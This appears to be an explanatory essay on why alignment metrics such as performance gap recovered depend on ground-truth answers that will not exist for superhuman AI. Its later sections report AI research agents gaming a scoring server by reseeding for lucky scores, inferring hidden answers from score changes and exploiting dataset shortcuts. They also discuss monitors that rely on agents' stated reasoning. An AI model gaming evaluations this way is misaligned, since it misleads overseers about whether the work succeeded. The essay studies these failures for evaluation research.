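# Alignment metrics that depend on answers we will not have for superhuman AI

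## What an oracle is and how a metric depends on it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Most current methods rely on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated behavior more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good behavior from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where they could not, in which a model more capable than any person writes a million lines of extremely complicated code and no human can reliably say whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

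Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people or trusted models supervise AI more capable than themselves. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the problem to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists proposals including debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a judge, and self-critique, in which a model points out flaws in its own output. Other schemes break a hard question into parts small enough for a person to check. Related research keeps the weak supervision and studies whether a strong model can generalize beyond it.

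Researchers usually test such a method by comparing its results with answers they believe are correct. But these methods are meant for situations where nobody has those answers, so it matters exactly how the answers affected the score.

### The terms, in one example

Suppose a company uses an AI model to review each change to its software and judge it safe or unsafe. The company's developers supervise the model, but other AI systems write the changes, and the developers can no longer understand the code. A method's *target setting* is the situation it is meant for. Here, that is the supervision of AI whose outputs no available person or trusted model can reliably judge.

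A research team wants to know whether a certain training method would produce a trustworthy reviewer. It cannot find out in the target setting, so it collects older, simpler changes, and security specialists spend weeks establishing which of them are safe. Junior developers label the same changes quickly and get 60% right. The team trains the reviewer on the juniors' labels and tests it on changes kept out of training, where its verdicts match the specialists' 72% of the time. The same model, trained on the specialists' labels instead, reaches 84%. (The numbers are invented.)

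The *oracle* is whatever an evaluation treats as the correct answer. Here it is the specialists, but it could also be the labels in a dataset, a stronger model, or a mechanical checker such as a program that verifies formal proofs. *Ground truth* means labels taken to be correct for a given set of questions. An oracle can be wrong, which makes the score wrong too. If the specialists mislabeled 5% of the changes, a flawless reviewer would score 95%, and a reviewer that reproduced the specialists' mistakes would score 100%. These errors hardly matter while the specialists are far better than the model, but they matter more as the model catches up.

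The *ceiling* is the best score assumed to be attainable, here 84%. A *proxy* is a quantity the team can measure without the oracle and uses in its place, such as the reviewer's stated confidence.

### Three jobs for one set of labels

The specialists' labels do more in this example than produce the final score, though scoring is their most visible job. Accuracy over *n* changes is

accuracy = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

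where f(xᵢ) is the reviewer's verdict on change *i*, yᵢ is the specialists' verdict, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Every term contains a yᵢ.

The labels also set the top of the scale, which is needed to judge whether an accuracy of 72% is good. The juniors scored 60% and the ceiling is 84%, so the reviewer covered 12 of the 24 points between them, or half. Weak-to-strong experiments call this ratio the performance gap recovered (PGR). *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) explains plainly why researchers want such a ceiling. It studies image classifiers that work from a selection of views of each image. An "oracle selector" uses the true label to pick the views, which no usable method could do, and so gives the best accuracy open to any rule that picks the same number of views. Without that figure "a small gain has no denominator", and nobody could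 state that a score captures 4.5% of the available gain. However, a ceiling like the one in the code example comes from a training run. If the team had trained its comparison model badly and reached only 78%, the same reviewer would have recovered two thirds of the gap instead of half.

The easiest use of the specialists' labels to overlook is choosing which version of the reviewer to report. The team probably tried several learning rates, prompts and stopping points and reported the best. If it used the specialists' labels to pick the best, those labels shaped the reviewer, even though the method description mentions only the juniors' labels and the formula for the metric is the same either way.

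The effect can be large. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared methods for training image classifiers that should keep working on data from a new source, or domain. One of their datasets, Colored MNIST, consists of handwritten digits in which the relation between image and label differs from domain to domain. They pitted ordinary training, which simply minimizes average error, against invariant risk minimization, a method designed to find features whose relation to the label stays the same across domains. They chose the settings for each in three ways:

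| Basis for choosing the settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Labeled data from the test domain (oracle) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The special method wins by almost 12 points when settings are chosen with the oracle, but it has no advantage when they are chosen with held-out data from the training domains, which is what a practitioner would have. Oracle access was limited to 20 queries per algorithm, one for each combination of settings, with no early stopping. Colored MNIST is the extreme case (across all seven datasets, oracle selection raised average accuracy by only about 2 points), but it shows that the choice of settings can account for a method's entire advantage. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm without a way of choosing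 its settings is incomplete.

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) found something similar in claims that language models can learn a task from a handful of examples. Earlier researchers had often chosen the prompt's wording using many more labeled examples than the handful they claimed to use. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only five examples, they obtained 20 to 40% of the best prompt's improvement over an average one. This method also had a roughly 27% chance of lowering accuracy by about 13% compared with picking a prompt at random.

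In their work on weak supervision of strong models, Burns and colleagues disclose that they checked results against ground truth many times while developing their methods, and that they kept their largest model and about half of their language tasks out of this process. They call it "cheating" to stop training when the ground-truth score peaks, and use it only to illustrate what ideal stopping could achieve. Holding tasks back guards against methods that suit only the development tasks, but it does not help a later user who has no labels for any task of the relevant kind.

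*AgentSSL* (2026) still describes model selection without a large labeled validation set as an open challenge. One reason is that a proxy can carry real information and still lead to the wrong choice of model. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) tested a proxy computed from a network's internal activations on models that predict molecular properties, protein fitness and drug response. On most tasks the proxy correlated with the generalization gap, which is a model's error in deployment minus its error in training. But a smaller gap does not always mean a lower deployment error. A model with a training error of 0.10 and a gap of 0.20 has a deployment error of 0.30, while one with a training error of 0.30 and a gap of 0.05 has a deployment error of 0.35. Selecting by a proxy that measured the gap perfectly would pick the second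 model, which is worse. On one protein task, the proxy beat ordinary validation in all 20 repetitions, but most of the networks it selected had collapsed to nearly constant output. This happened to give a low average error but was useless for telling one protein variant from another.

Even the usual measure of a proxy's quality brings the oracle back. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) defines *selection regret* as

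regret = O* − O(ŝ),

where O* is the best oracle score that any setting achieves and O(ŝ) is the oracle score of the setting ŝ that the proxy picked out. Both terms need the truth, so the study computes them on synthetic data. A proxy therefore earns its reputation in places where nobody needed it.

### What remains when the oracle is gone

For every metric in the alignment literature, we can ask which numbers researchers can still compute without the oracle and what they can learn from those numbers. The answers for the code reviewer follow.

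| Number | Computable without the specialists? | What it shows then |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's accuracy (72%) | No | – |
| Junior developers' accuracy (60%) | No | – |
| Ceiling (84%) and share of the gap recovered | No | – |
| Best of several settings | Only by proxy | A choice of unknown quality |
| Reviewer's agreement with the juniors | Yes | How far it departs from its supervisors, but not whether it is correcting them |
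| Agreement between verdicts on two equivalent versions of a change | Yes | An error wherever the verdicts conflict; nothing certain where they agree |

People tend to forget the second row, but the bottom of the scale needs the oracle as much as the top does, because a supervisor who cannot follow the code cannot say how often their own labels are right either. The rows also differ in what happens without an oracle. If the team lacks one for scoring, it has the same reviewer but does not know how good it is, whereas if it lacks one for choosing, it may end up with a different and worse reviewer.

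In almost every published experiment, the researchers have the oracle and only withhold it from the method. Neither the reviewer nor the juniors see the specialists' labels, but the team has them in a file. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that there will be no ground truth for tasks beyond human evaluation, and that they allow themselves access to ground truth in their experiments for scientific purposes. The evaluation of a method that uses no labels can therefore still depend on them completely.

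For some tasks, nobody has an oracle. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike said that a good test of assisted supervision needs real-world tasks that are too difficult for people to evaluate directly but still have some ground truth. These requirements conflict, which Leike called "the whole problem". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, AI Security Institute, 2026) suggests two kinds of stand-in: tasks that a specialist finds easy to judge and a non-specialist finds hard, and finished research problems whose results came out after a model's training data ends. Somebody has the answer in both cases, but when nobody does, a bad method may give no sign that it is bad. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that the inadequacy of methods that draw out a model's knowledge without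 labels "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically".

### The oracle problem in software testing

The word "oracle" comes from software engineers, who met this difficulty decades earlier. Testing a program means running it on some input and deciding whether the output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the problem as distinguishing correct behavior from potentially incorrect behavior for a given input; where no automatic means exists, a human has to decide. Elaine Weyuker gave the classic statement in 1982, calling a program "non-testable" if no oracle for it exists or if working out the right output is possible in principle but too difficult in practice.

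The best-known way to test a program without an oracle is metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced in a 1998 technical report, later made available as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). The tester checks whether several outputs are consistent with each other, rather than whether any one of them is right. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) explains the method with the sine function. Suppose a program reports that sin(12) is −0.5365, and the tester doesn't know whether that is correct. Since sin(x) = sin(π − x), the tester can run the program again on π − 12 and compare the two outputs. The procedure has three steps: find a relation that any correct program must satisfy, generate ordinary test inputs, then transform each input as the relation prescribes and check the pair of outputs. The method also works outside arithmetic. For example,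 a search engine should not return more results for a longer query. In the survey's example, a search for "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and one for "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, which satisfies the relation.

Failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it. A violation probably means that one of the two outputs is wrong, though it doesn't show which. *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) points out that the absence of violations does not guarantee a program without faults. A program that returned x(π − x) instead of the sine would pass the test above for every x. A violation can also mislead if the relation does not hold for the input being tested. For example, the shortest routes from A to B and from B to A may differ in length if there are one-way streets. For the code reviewer, the equivalent test would be to rename the variables in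 a change and see whether the verdict flips. Consistency checks on AI models follow the same pattern, so passing them is also weaker evidence than failing them.

### The argument from analogy

Most alignment studies take another way around the missing oracle. They test a method where they can check the answers and infer that it will work where they cannot. Written out, the argument runs:

1. In a setting where researchers have the answers, the method works.
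2. The target setting resembles that one in whatever made the method work.
3. So the method will work in the target setting.

The experiment supports the first premise, and the second has to come from somewhere else. Burns and colleagues, who let a weak model stand in for the human supervisor and a stronger model for the superhuman one, name the analogy as such and discuss where it might break. Taking their concerns together with those of Bowkis and colleagues and the work on model selection, at least the following would have to carry over:

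- The supervisors' errors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans think, so they may imitate human mistakes more readily than today's strong models imitate the mistakes of weak ones.
- The way the model came by its knowledge. Test questions that people can answer have often appeared, in some form, in the text a model was trained on. Superhuman knowledge might never have appeared there, and could be harder to draw out.
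- The nature of the task. Researchers can score tasks with clear right answers, while much of what needs supervising calls for judgment, on which experts disagree and may share the same blind spots.
- The ranking of methods and settings. The variant that won with the answers in hand has to remain the best, or at least a good one, without them.
- The model's conduct. Misbehavior in current models is often easy to catch because they spell out their intentions in their written reasoning. A more capable model might behave well only where it expects someone to check.

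The argument still has some value. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that all machine learning relies on an untestable assumption that future data will resemble training data in some way. They compare this to Newton's theory of gravitation, which nobody could prove but which kept passing tests. The comparison is fair for most engineering, where people discover mistaken assumptions through use and correct them. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that alignment can't rely on this kind of correction, because nobody can responsibly deploy a possibly dangerous system just to see whether the assessment was right.

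Researchers can still strengthen the second premise piece by piece. For instance, Burns and colleagues propose having third-grade children supervise a strong model in place of the weak model, to see whether human errors change the result. Every such experiment still needs someone who knows the answers. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to close the remaining gap. Researchers could understand generalization well enough to predict it without measuring it, or they could get better at judging the hard task itself, which is the original aim of scalable oversight.

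## Weak-to-strong experiments scored against a model trained on the true answers

The best-known experiment that relies on this argument from analogy uses a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superhuman AI. Burns and colleagues ran it at OpenAI in 2023, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that later researchers have kept the same procedure. It involves three training runs, each of which fine-tunes a model, meaning that it trains an already pretrained model further on one task.

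1. The researchers fine-tune the small model on ground truth and measure its accuracy on test questions, the *weak performance*. This model is the weak supervisor. It then labels a fresh set of examples, and some of its labels are wrong.
2. They fine-tune the large model on the supervisor's labels alone. This model is the strong student.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its accuracy is the ceiling, which Burns and colleagues take to represent everything the strong model knows about the task.

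The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, one that matches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score.

The experiments depend on ground truth more than the formula shows. They use it to score all three models and to train both the ceiling and the supervisor. People who supervise a superhuman model will not have learned the task from an answer key, so their mistakes may differ in kind from those of a small model that did.

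### How the ceiling moves the score

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right and the student gets 72%. The PGR then depends on how well the third model did:

| Ceiling | Gap above the supervisor | Student's gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 16 points | 12 points | 0.75 |
| 80% | 20 points | 12 points | 0.60 |
| 90% | 30 points | 12 points | 0.40 |

The student is the same model in every row. As with the code reviewer, a carelessly trained ceiling model raises the student's PGR. A team that finds a better way to train on ground truth will lower the PGR of every student it has already tested. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues gave the student an extra round of training on unlabeled text. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the ceiling model the same extra round, and PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 points.

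The name "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because a student can score above it. In experiments with a DeepSeek model for mathematics, *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports scores of 11.4% for the supervisor, 19.6% for the ceiling and 21.8% for the best student, a PGR of 127%. The results also depend heavily on the filtering threshold. The first stage of the method reached a PGR of 120% with a threshold of 30%, but only 7% with a threshold of 90%. Plain training on the weak labels gave 66%, so a user who had no true answers and guessed the threshold badly would have been better off without the method.

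The ratio becomes unstable when the ceiling is barely above the supervisor. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied reward models, which predict which of two answers people prefer. In one of their comparisons, the supervisor scored 71.05% and the ceiling 71.31%. One student scored 73.80%, for a PGR of more than 1,000%, and another scored 67.63%, for a PGR of about −1,300%. The denominator, the gap between supervisor and ceiling, was 0.26 points, while the scores of those two models varied by about 0.7 points between training runs. Another pair of runs could easily have made the gap negative, which would have given the better student the negative PGR.

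Le and colleagues print the gain of 12 points next to PGR. Researchers can still report this gain without a ceiling, but they cannot say whether it is most of what was possible or a small part of it. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes a different comparison for people who have a few true labels. It divides the excess error of a strong model fine-tuned on those labels by the excess error of the weakly supervised student. If the ratio is below 1, the weak labels weren't worth using. This comparison needs no ceiling model, but it needs ground truth to measure both errors.

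Without any labels the gain disappears as well, and the only number left from the three runs is how often the student and the supervisor agree. On yes-or-no questions this number has a simple relation to the gain. Where the two models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those questions make no difference to the comparison. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a share *d* of the questions and the student is right on a share *q* of those, then

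student − weak = d · (2q − 1).

Let *d* be 20%. A student that is right in 80% of the disagreements gains 12 points and reaches 72%, while one that is right in 20% of them loses 12 points and falls to 48%. Both students agree with the supervisor 80% of the time. Counting the disagreements doesn't require the true answers, and the count limits the possible change to 20 points up or down, but measuring *q* does require them. A later section examines the assumptions behind a theorem that guarantees a gain from disagreement. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives another label-free quantity from the two models' internal representations. This quantity correlated strongly with the student's performance across dozens of weak supervisors, but establishing the correlation required labels.

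### What Burns and colleagues found in 2023

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Burns and colleagues tested them on chess puzzles, the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, and 22 public language datasets, which they converted to yes-or-no questions.

Students beat their supervisors almost everywhere, but by very different amounts. On the language datasets, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess, they recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modeling, they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. This was the most discouraging result, because reward modeling is the task closest to actual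 alignment work. Larger students recovered a larger share of the gap on the language datasets but a smaller share on chess, which makes it hard to extrapolate to the much larger difference in ability between people and a superhuman model.

Burns and colleagues' most successful remedy was an auxiliary confidence loss. Ordinary training penalizes the student whenever it departs from a weak label. The confidence loss adds a term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own prediction, even when that prediction contradicts the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small. On chess, a different technique helped, in which each model supervises a slightly larger one, up to the largest. It brought only small improvements on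 language tasks and none on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues say that none of their methods works in all settings. Someone with a new task would have to choose among them without PGR, which the researchers used to tell which method suited which task.

#### When to stop training

A student with unlimited data that fitted the weak labels perfectly would reproduce its supervisor, and its PGR would be zero. With plain training, a positive PGR therefore depends on the student not fully fitting the weak labels. On reward modeling, when the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy rose at first, then began to fall well before it had gone through the training data once. A developer without ground truth would see no sign of the decline, since the student's fit to its training labels would presumably keep improving.

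Burns and colleagues measured how much PGR improved when they stopped training at peak accuracy on the true labels. On reward modeling, it rose by about 5 percentage points. On the language datasets, it rose by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping when the fit to held-out weak labels was best. Stopping by weak labels does not require the true answers, so the 10-point difference is the PGR lost by not having them for this one decision. Where the gap between the models was large, the difference was 15 points with plain training and only about 5 with the confidence loss, which suggests that a better training objective can partly make up for not knowing when to stop.

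The researchers' repeated checks against ground truth during development gave them a milder form of the same help.

#### Signs of copied errors

Students trained without special methods agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which implies that the students were copying mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 60% of the questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they can both be right on at most 60%, so they must give the same wrong answer on at least 20%. This calculation requires the supervisor's accuracy, which we won't know when supervising superhuman AI.

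Another experiment suggests that training on weak labels can improve a model more than its answers show. Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from a model's internal activations. With true labels, a probe on the original strong model reached 72% accuracy, and full fine-tuning reached 82%. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on true ones, the probe reached 78%, noticeably better than that model's own answers. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the right answer easier to extract from the model's activations, but the researchers still needed true labels to train the probe.

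#### Two reasons to expect worse

Two of the doubts about the analogy come from Burns and colleagues themselves, and both could make today's PGR too high.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" uses the term imitation saliency for one difference between its experiments and human supervision of superhuman models. A superhuman model may copy human mistakes more readily than today's students copy those of weak models. In the paper's experiments, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, even though the training rewarded copying. This is encouraging for models supervised by other models, but it may not hold for human errors, which are common in the text that models learn from.

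The other is pretraining leakage. The student's pretraining data may have included answers to questions like those in the test, so the weak labels may only need to bring out what it already learned. Burns and colleagues tested this by using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a much better vision model that had been pretrained without class labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet, so leakage is not the whole explanation, at least for concepts that people can easily name.

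### How much of the shortfall PGR measures

In most of these experiments, the test questions resemble the training questions. But a human supervisor would probably have to train a model on things people can judge and then rely on it for things they can't. Le and colleagues came somewhat closer to that situation by training reward models on one preference dataset and testing them on others. They used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, and didn't train on any labels from the test dataset.

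One of their pairs shows that a respectable PGR can be misleading. They trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, with a small Llama model as supervisor and a larger one as student. On held-out HelpSteer3 questions, the supervisor scored 74.0%, the student 75.7% and the ceiling 79.3%, so PGR was 32%. But on another helpfulness dataset, from Anthropic, the student scored 54.4%, where guessing gives 50%. A strong model trained on that dataset's true labels scored 72.6%.

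The student was thus 18.2 points short. To find out why, Le and colleagues looked at the strong model trained on HelpSteer3's *true* labels, which scored 61.0% on the Anthropic questions. In general, for a student trained on a source dataset S and tested on a target dataset T,

distance to ceiling = (ceiling trained on T − ceiling trained on S) + (ceiling trained on S − student),

with all accuracies measured on T. The first bracket is the transfer loss, the points a model loses by training on the wrong dataset even with perfect labels. Here it is 11.7 points. The second bracket, 6.6 points here, is the loss from weak supervision.

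Most pairs were less extreme. Averaged over all of them, in percentage points:

| Training method | Transfer loss | Weak-supervision loss | Distance to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on weak labels | 5.22 | 1.15 | 6.37 |
| Confidence loss | 5.22 | 1.05 | 6.27 |
| SEAM (the strong model writes reasons, the weak model picks the label) | 5.22 | 2.83 | 8.05 |
| ANCHOR (limits how far the student's internal representations drift) | 5.22 | 0.23 | 5.45 |

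ANCHOR, the method Le and colleagues propose, removes most of the loss that comes from weak labels but doesn't reduce the transfer loss, which is larger. A student with a PGR of 1 on the source dataset matches a model trained on that dataset's true labels, but it would still fall about five points short on a new dataset. A high PGR on the source dataset doesn't guarantee even a modest gain on another. In one case, a student trained with the confidence loss reached a PGR of 1,537% on its training dataset, then did slightly worse than the weak supervisor on another harmlessness dataset.

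The transfer loss may exaggerate what the models failed to learn. HelpSteer3's labels come from several human annotators per question, while the labels in another dataset, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4's ratings. If the two sources disagree about what a helpful answer is, a model that learned the first perfectly will lose points on the second. The datasets also differ in text length and style, and Le and colleagues say they can't separate these causes. A supervisor in the target setting also couldn't compute either half of the distance, because both include an accuracy on T.

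### Agents that search for a higher PGR

In these studies, people devised the methods and used PGR to score them. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic had AI agents devise the methods instead. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel. Each had its own workspace, a vague suggestion of where to start, and access to a forum where the agents shared results. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer.

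For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. The test included questions from datasets other than the training data, so the agents' score reflects more than a fit to that data.

The methods used no true labels. The agents built them from signals such as whether the student's preference stays the same when the two answers swap places, or whether similar examples have the same weak label. But the agents found these methods by submitting predictions, as often as they liked, to a server that held the true answers and returned a PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set "essentially" a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods rather than for judging the chosen one. A reader who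 saw only a method's description could miss this and conclude that the method was ready for the target setting.

#### How a withheld answer key shapes the result

Choosing the student model with the highest test score inflates the reported result, even without any cheating. If 100 students each have a true accuracy of 72% and take a 1,000-question test, chance will typically move each score by about 1.4 points. If these variations are independent, the highest score will be around 75.6%. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 80%, the reported performance gap recovered (PGR) will then be 0.78 instead of the true 0.60.

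Some agents did exploit this. They trained many versions that differed only in their random starting point, kept the one that happened to score highest and built on it. Others found regularities in the data that had nothing to do with weak supervision. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and had the student use it. On code, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, or worked out which model had written each one and how reliable that model usually was. They also inferred some of the hidden answers from how the score changed between submissions. The researchers had predicted none of this, and agents found new tricks after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

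Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries, so the tricks do not account for the 0.97. They do show that PGR depends only on the student's final accuracy and not on how the student reached it. For instance, running a program is a good way to judge it, but does not test whether a weak supervisor can draw out what a strong model knows. On mathematics and code, methods that relied on patterns in the data also did well on the harder or newer questions meant to expose them.

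#### Mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

A better safeguard is to test the methods on a task the agents never searched on. The researchers applied two of the methods found on chat preferences to mathematics and code, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the best human-tuned result on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. This is good evidence that the gains on chat were real, since luck on that test could not carry over to mathematics. However, a user without labels would have to choose the new settings by some proxy.

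The researchers then tried to improve Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training infrastructure and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method they used the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on chat preferences. Nobody has reported how the 0.97 method would have done on Sonnet 4.

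To judge the explanation they offer, one has to know how this method works.

1. The strong model, before any training, sees two answers and has to choose A or B. It does so under several wordings and in both orders. The difference between the log-probabilities it gives to A and to B is its margin.
2. From the margins and the supervisor's confidence, the method estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on examples of each kind.
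3. Bayes' rule combines the two sources: P(true label | weak label) ∝ P(weak label | true label) × P(true label | margins).
4. The student trains on these probabilities. The method then repeats the estimate with the student's predictions, twice.

Wen and colleagues report that the margins on the production data were too weak to correct the labels. If the strong model favors neither label, the last factor in the formula is one half for both, and the result follows the weak label wherever the supervisor is better than chance. The student then learns from nearly the same labels as before. Wen and colleagues suspect "an elicitation failure on our part rather than a fundamental limitation", because they had asked the model for only a single letter. Letting it reason before choosing might have produced clearer margins.

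This explanation is plausible, and the failure on code supports it. The method that did harm there also relied on the strong model's unaided predictions, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. But the researchers did not rerun the experiment with better questions, so the explanation remains a guess. A less favorable explanation is that the agents selected the method because it suited two particular Qwen models and one kind of data, and that much of its advantage did not carry over to other models and data. Wen and colleagues partly accept this when they write that agents' ideas tend to exploit structures specific to the datasets and models they worked with.

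A careful user in the target setting could see weak margins without any labels and realize that the method has no useful signal, but strong margins in favor of wrong answers would look just like success. The researchers needed a held-out evaluation to know that the gain on Sonnet 4 was only half a point.

#### What the agents would optimize without the key

Anthropic hopes that agents working to raise PGR will discover ways of supervising that work across many fields. Researchers could then use these to train agents to judge vaguer work that has no answer key, such as whether a research project is well planned. Bowkis and colleagues, who cite the April study as an example of agents optimizing an alignment metric, point out that people still have to decide whether a better score reflects a better method. Where there is no metric, training would reward research that human reviewers approve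 of, so the mistakes that survive would mainly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

The agents' behavior under PGR makes this easy to believe. They looked for whatever raised the score, and the researchers caught them because the tricks were still simple enough to recognize. But the best method worked almost as well on mathematics, and the hope will look better founded if later methods carry over as well to many more fields. The results on code and on Sonnet 4 are reasons to want that evidence before relying on those methods.

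### A perfect score in place of the ceiling

In August 2026 a second group, with two members in common, gave agents a different target. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten known faults of language models, among them deception, hallucination and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each fault has several public benchmarks. The agents devised ways of training small open models to do better on them, and the researchers scored each benchmark as

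closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the same model's score before training and 1 is a perfect score. Anthropic calls this the percentage of the "safety gap closed". A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.88 has closed 80% of it.

The formula looks like PGR, but it uses no supervisor or ceiling model, so a poorly trained comparison model can't inflate the score, and the score can't exceed 100%. However, it doesn't show how well the model could have done. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in the first version of the paper that the agents closed 26% of the gap on sycophancy and 96% on reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for a goal instead of doing what the user wants). The low figure may mean that the method is bad, or that a model with two billion parameters can't do much better. A trained ceiling is an imperfect attempt to distinguish between these explanations.

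Relying on a perfect score also means assuming that the labels are correct. The researchers inspected about 25 examples from each benchmark before including it. Even if none of 25 randomly chosen examples is mislabeled, the true error rate could be as high as 11% (at 95% confidence).

Chen and colleagues score each fault by taking the geometric mean of the closed fractions on three to five benchmarks. For closed fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57 and the geometric mean is 0.40. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the score is zero. This makes it hard to score well by specializing. In a separate test, agents that optimized a single benchmark did not find methods that generalized, which confirmed that the precaution was needed.

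On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, and six experienced researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. The comparison is less informative because the researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it, while the agents' best methods came from about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues note both differences, and also that picking the best of many noisy scores biases the result upward. The agents' advantage shrinks to about 20% when they are compared with the best human idea instead of the average.

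#### The withheld tests

This part of the study is stronger because the agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions. For each fault, the researchers also withheld another test of the same kind of failure with different material. This was usually a separate benchmark, such as a dataset of edited summaries for hallucination. Where they could not find one, they withheld part of a benchmark, such as a set of text-adventure games for power seeking. The top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on the withheld test for all ten faults.

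The researchers then used the withheld test to choose which of the leading methods to examine further. As they point out, this turned it into a validation set, so they needed another test. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario and talks to the model being tested, and a judge model rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. The chosen methods improved on the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

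The April study had no test as clean as this. Its test still relied on another model's judgment, and one side experiment shows how much benchmark and Petri scores can differ. Chen and colleagues repeated the search on sycophancy with a rule that admitted only novel ideas. The winner beat the ordinary search's winner on the benchmarks, so someone who had only those scores would have picked it. But it did worse under Petri, where it was barely safer than the untrained model.

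The monitor found less cheating than one might have feared after April. The monitor, a Claude model, read the records of all 1,601 attempts and flagged 39. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and one such attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard. None became a method that the researchers reported. The monitor relied partly on agents stating their intentions in their reasoning, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

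The check on side effects was much looser. A method failed if it significantly reduced the model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as significant. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but every method passed. The paper's abstract first described the methods as "preserving general capability". The later version says "largely preserving" and explains in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse but not smaller losses.

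Another experiment is closer to the target setting because the supervisor was the weaker model. Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which ranks slightly above it on a general capability index. In 60 hours and with about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing Petri scores, so the Petri audit was no longer the independent test it had been in the main experiments.

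The weaker model also did not have to judge its successor's behavior, because the audit did that. The audit covered only the ten faults that researchers already knew how to describe. A new or very rare fault may have no benchmark, and then the agents "have nothing to hill-climb against", as Chen and colleagues write.

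## Oversight experiments scored by experts or hidden answer keys

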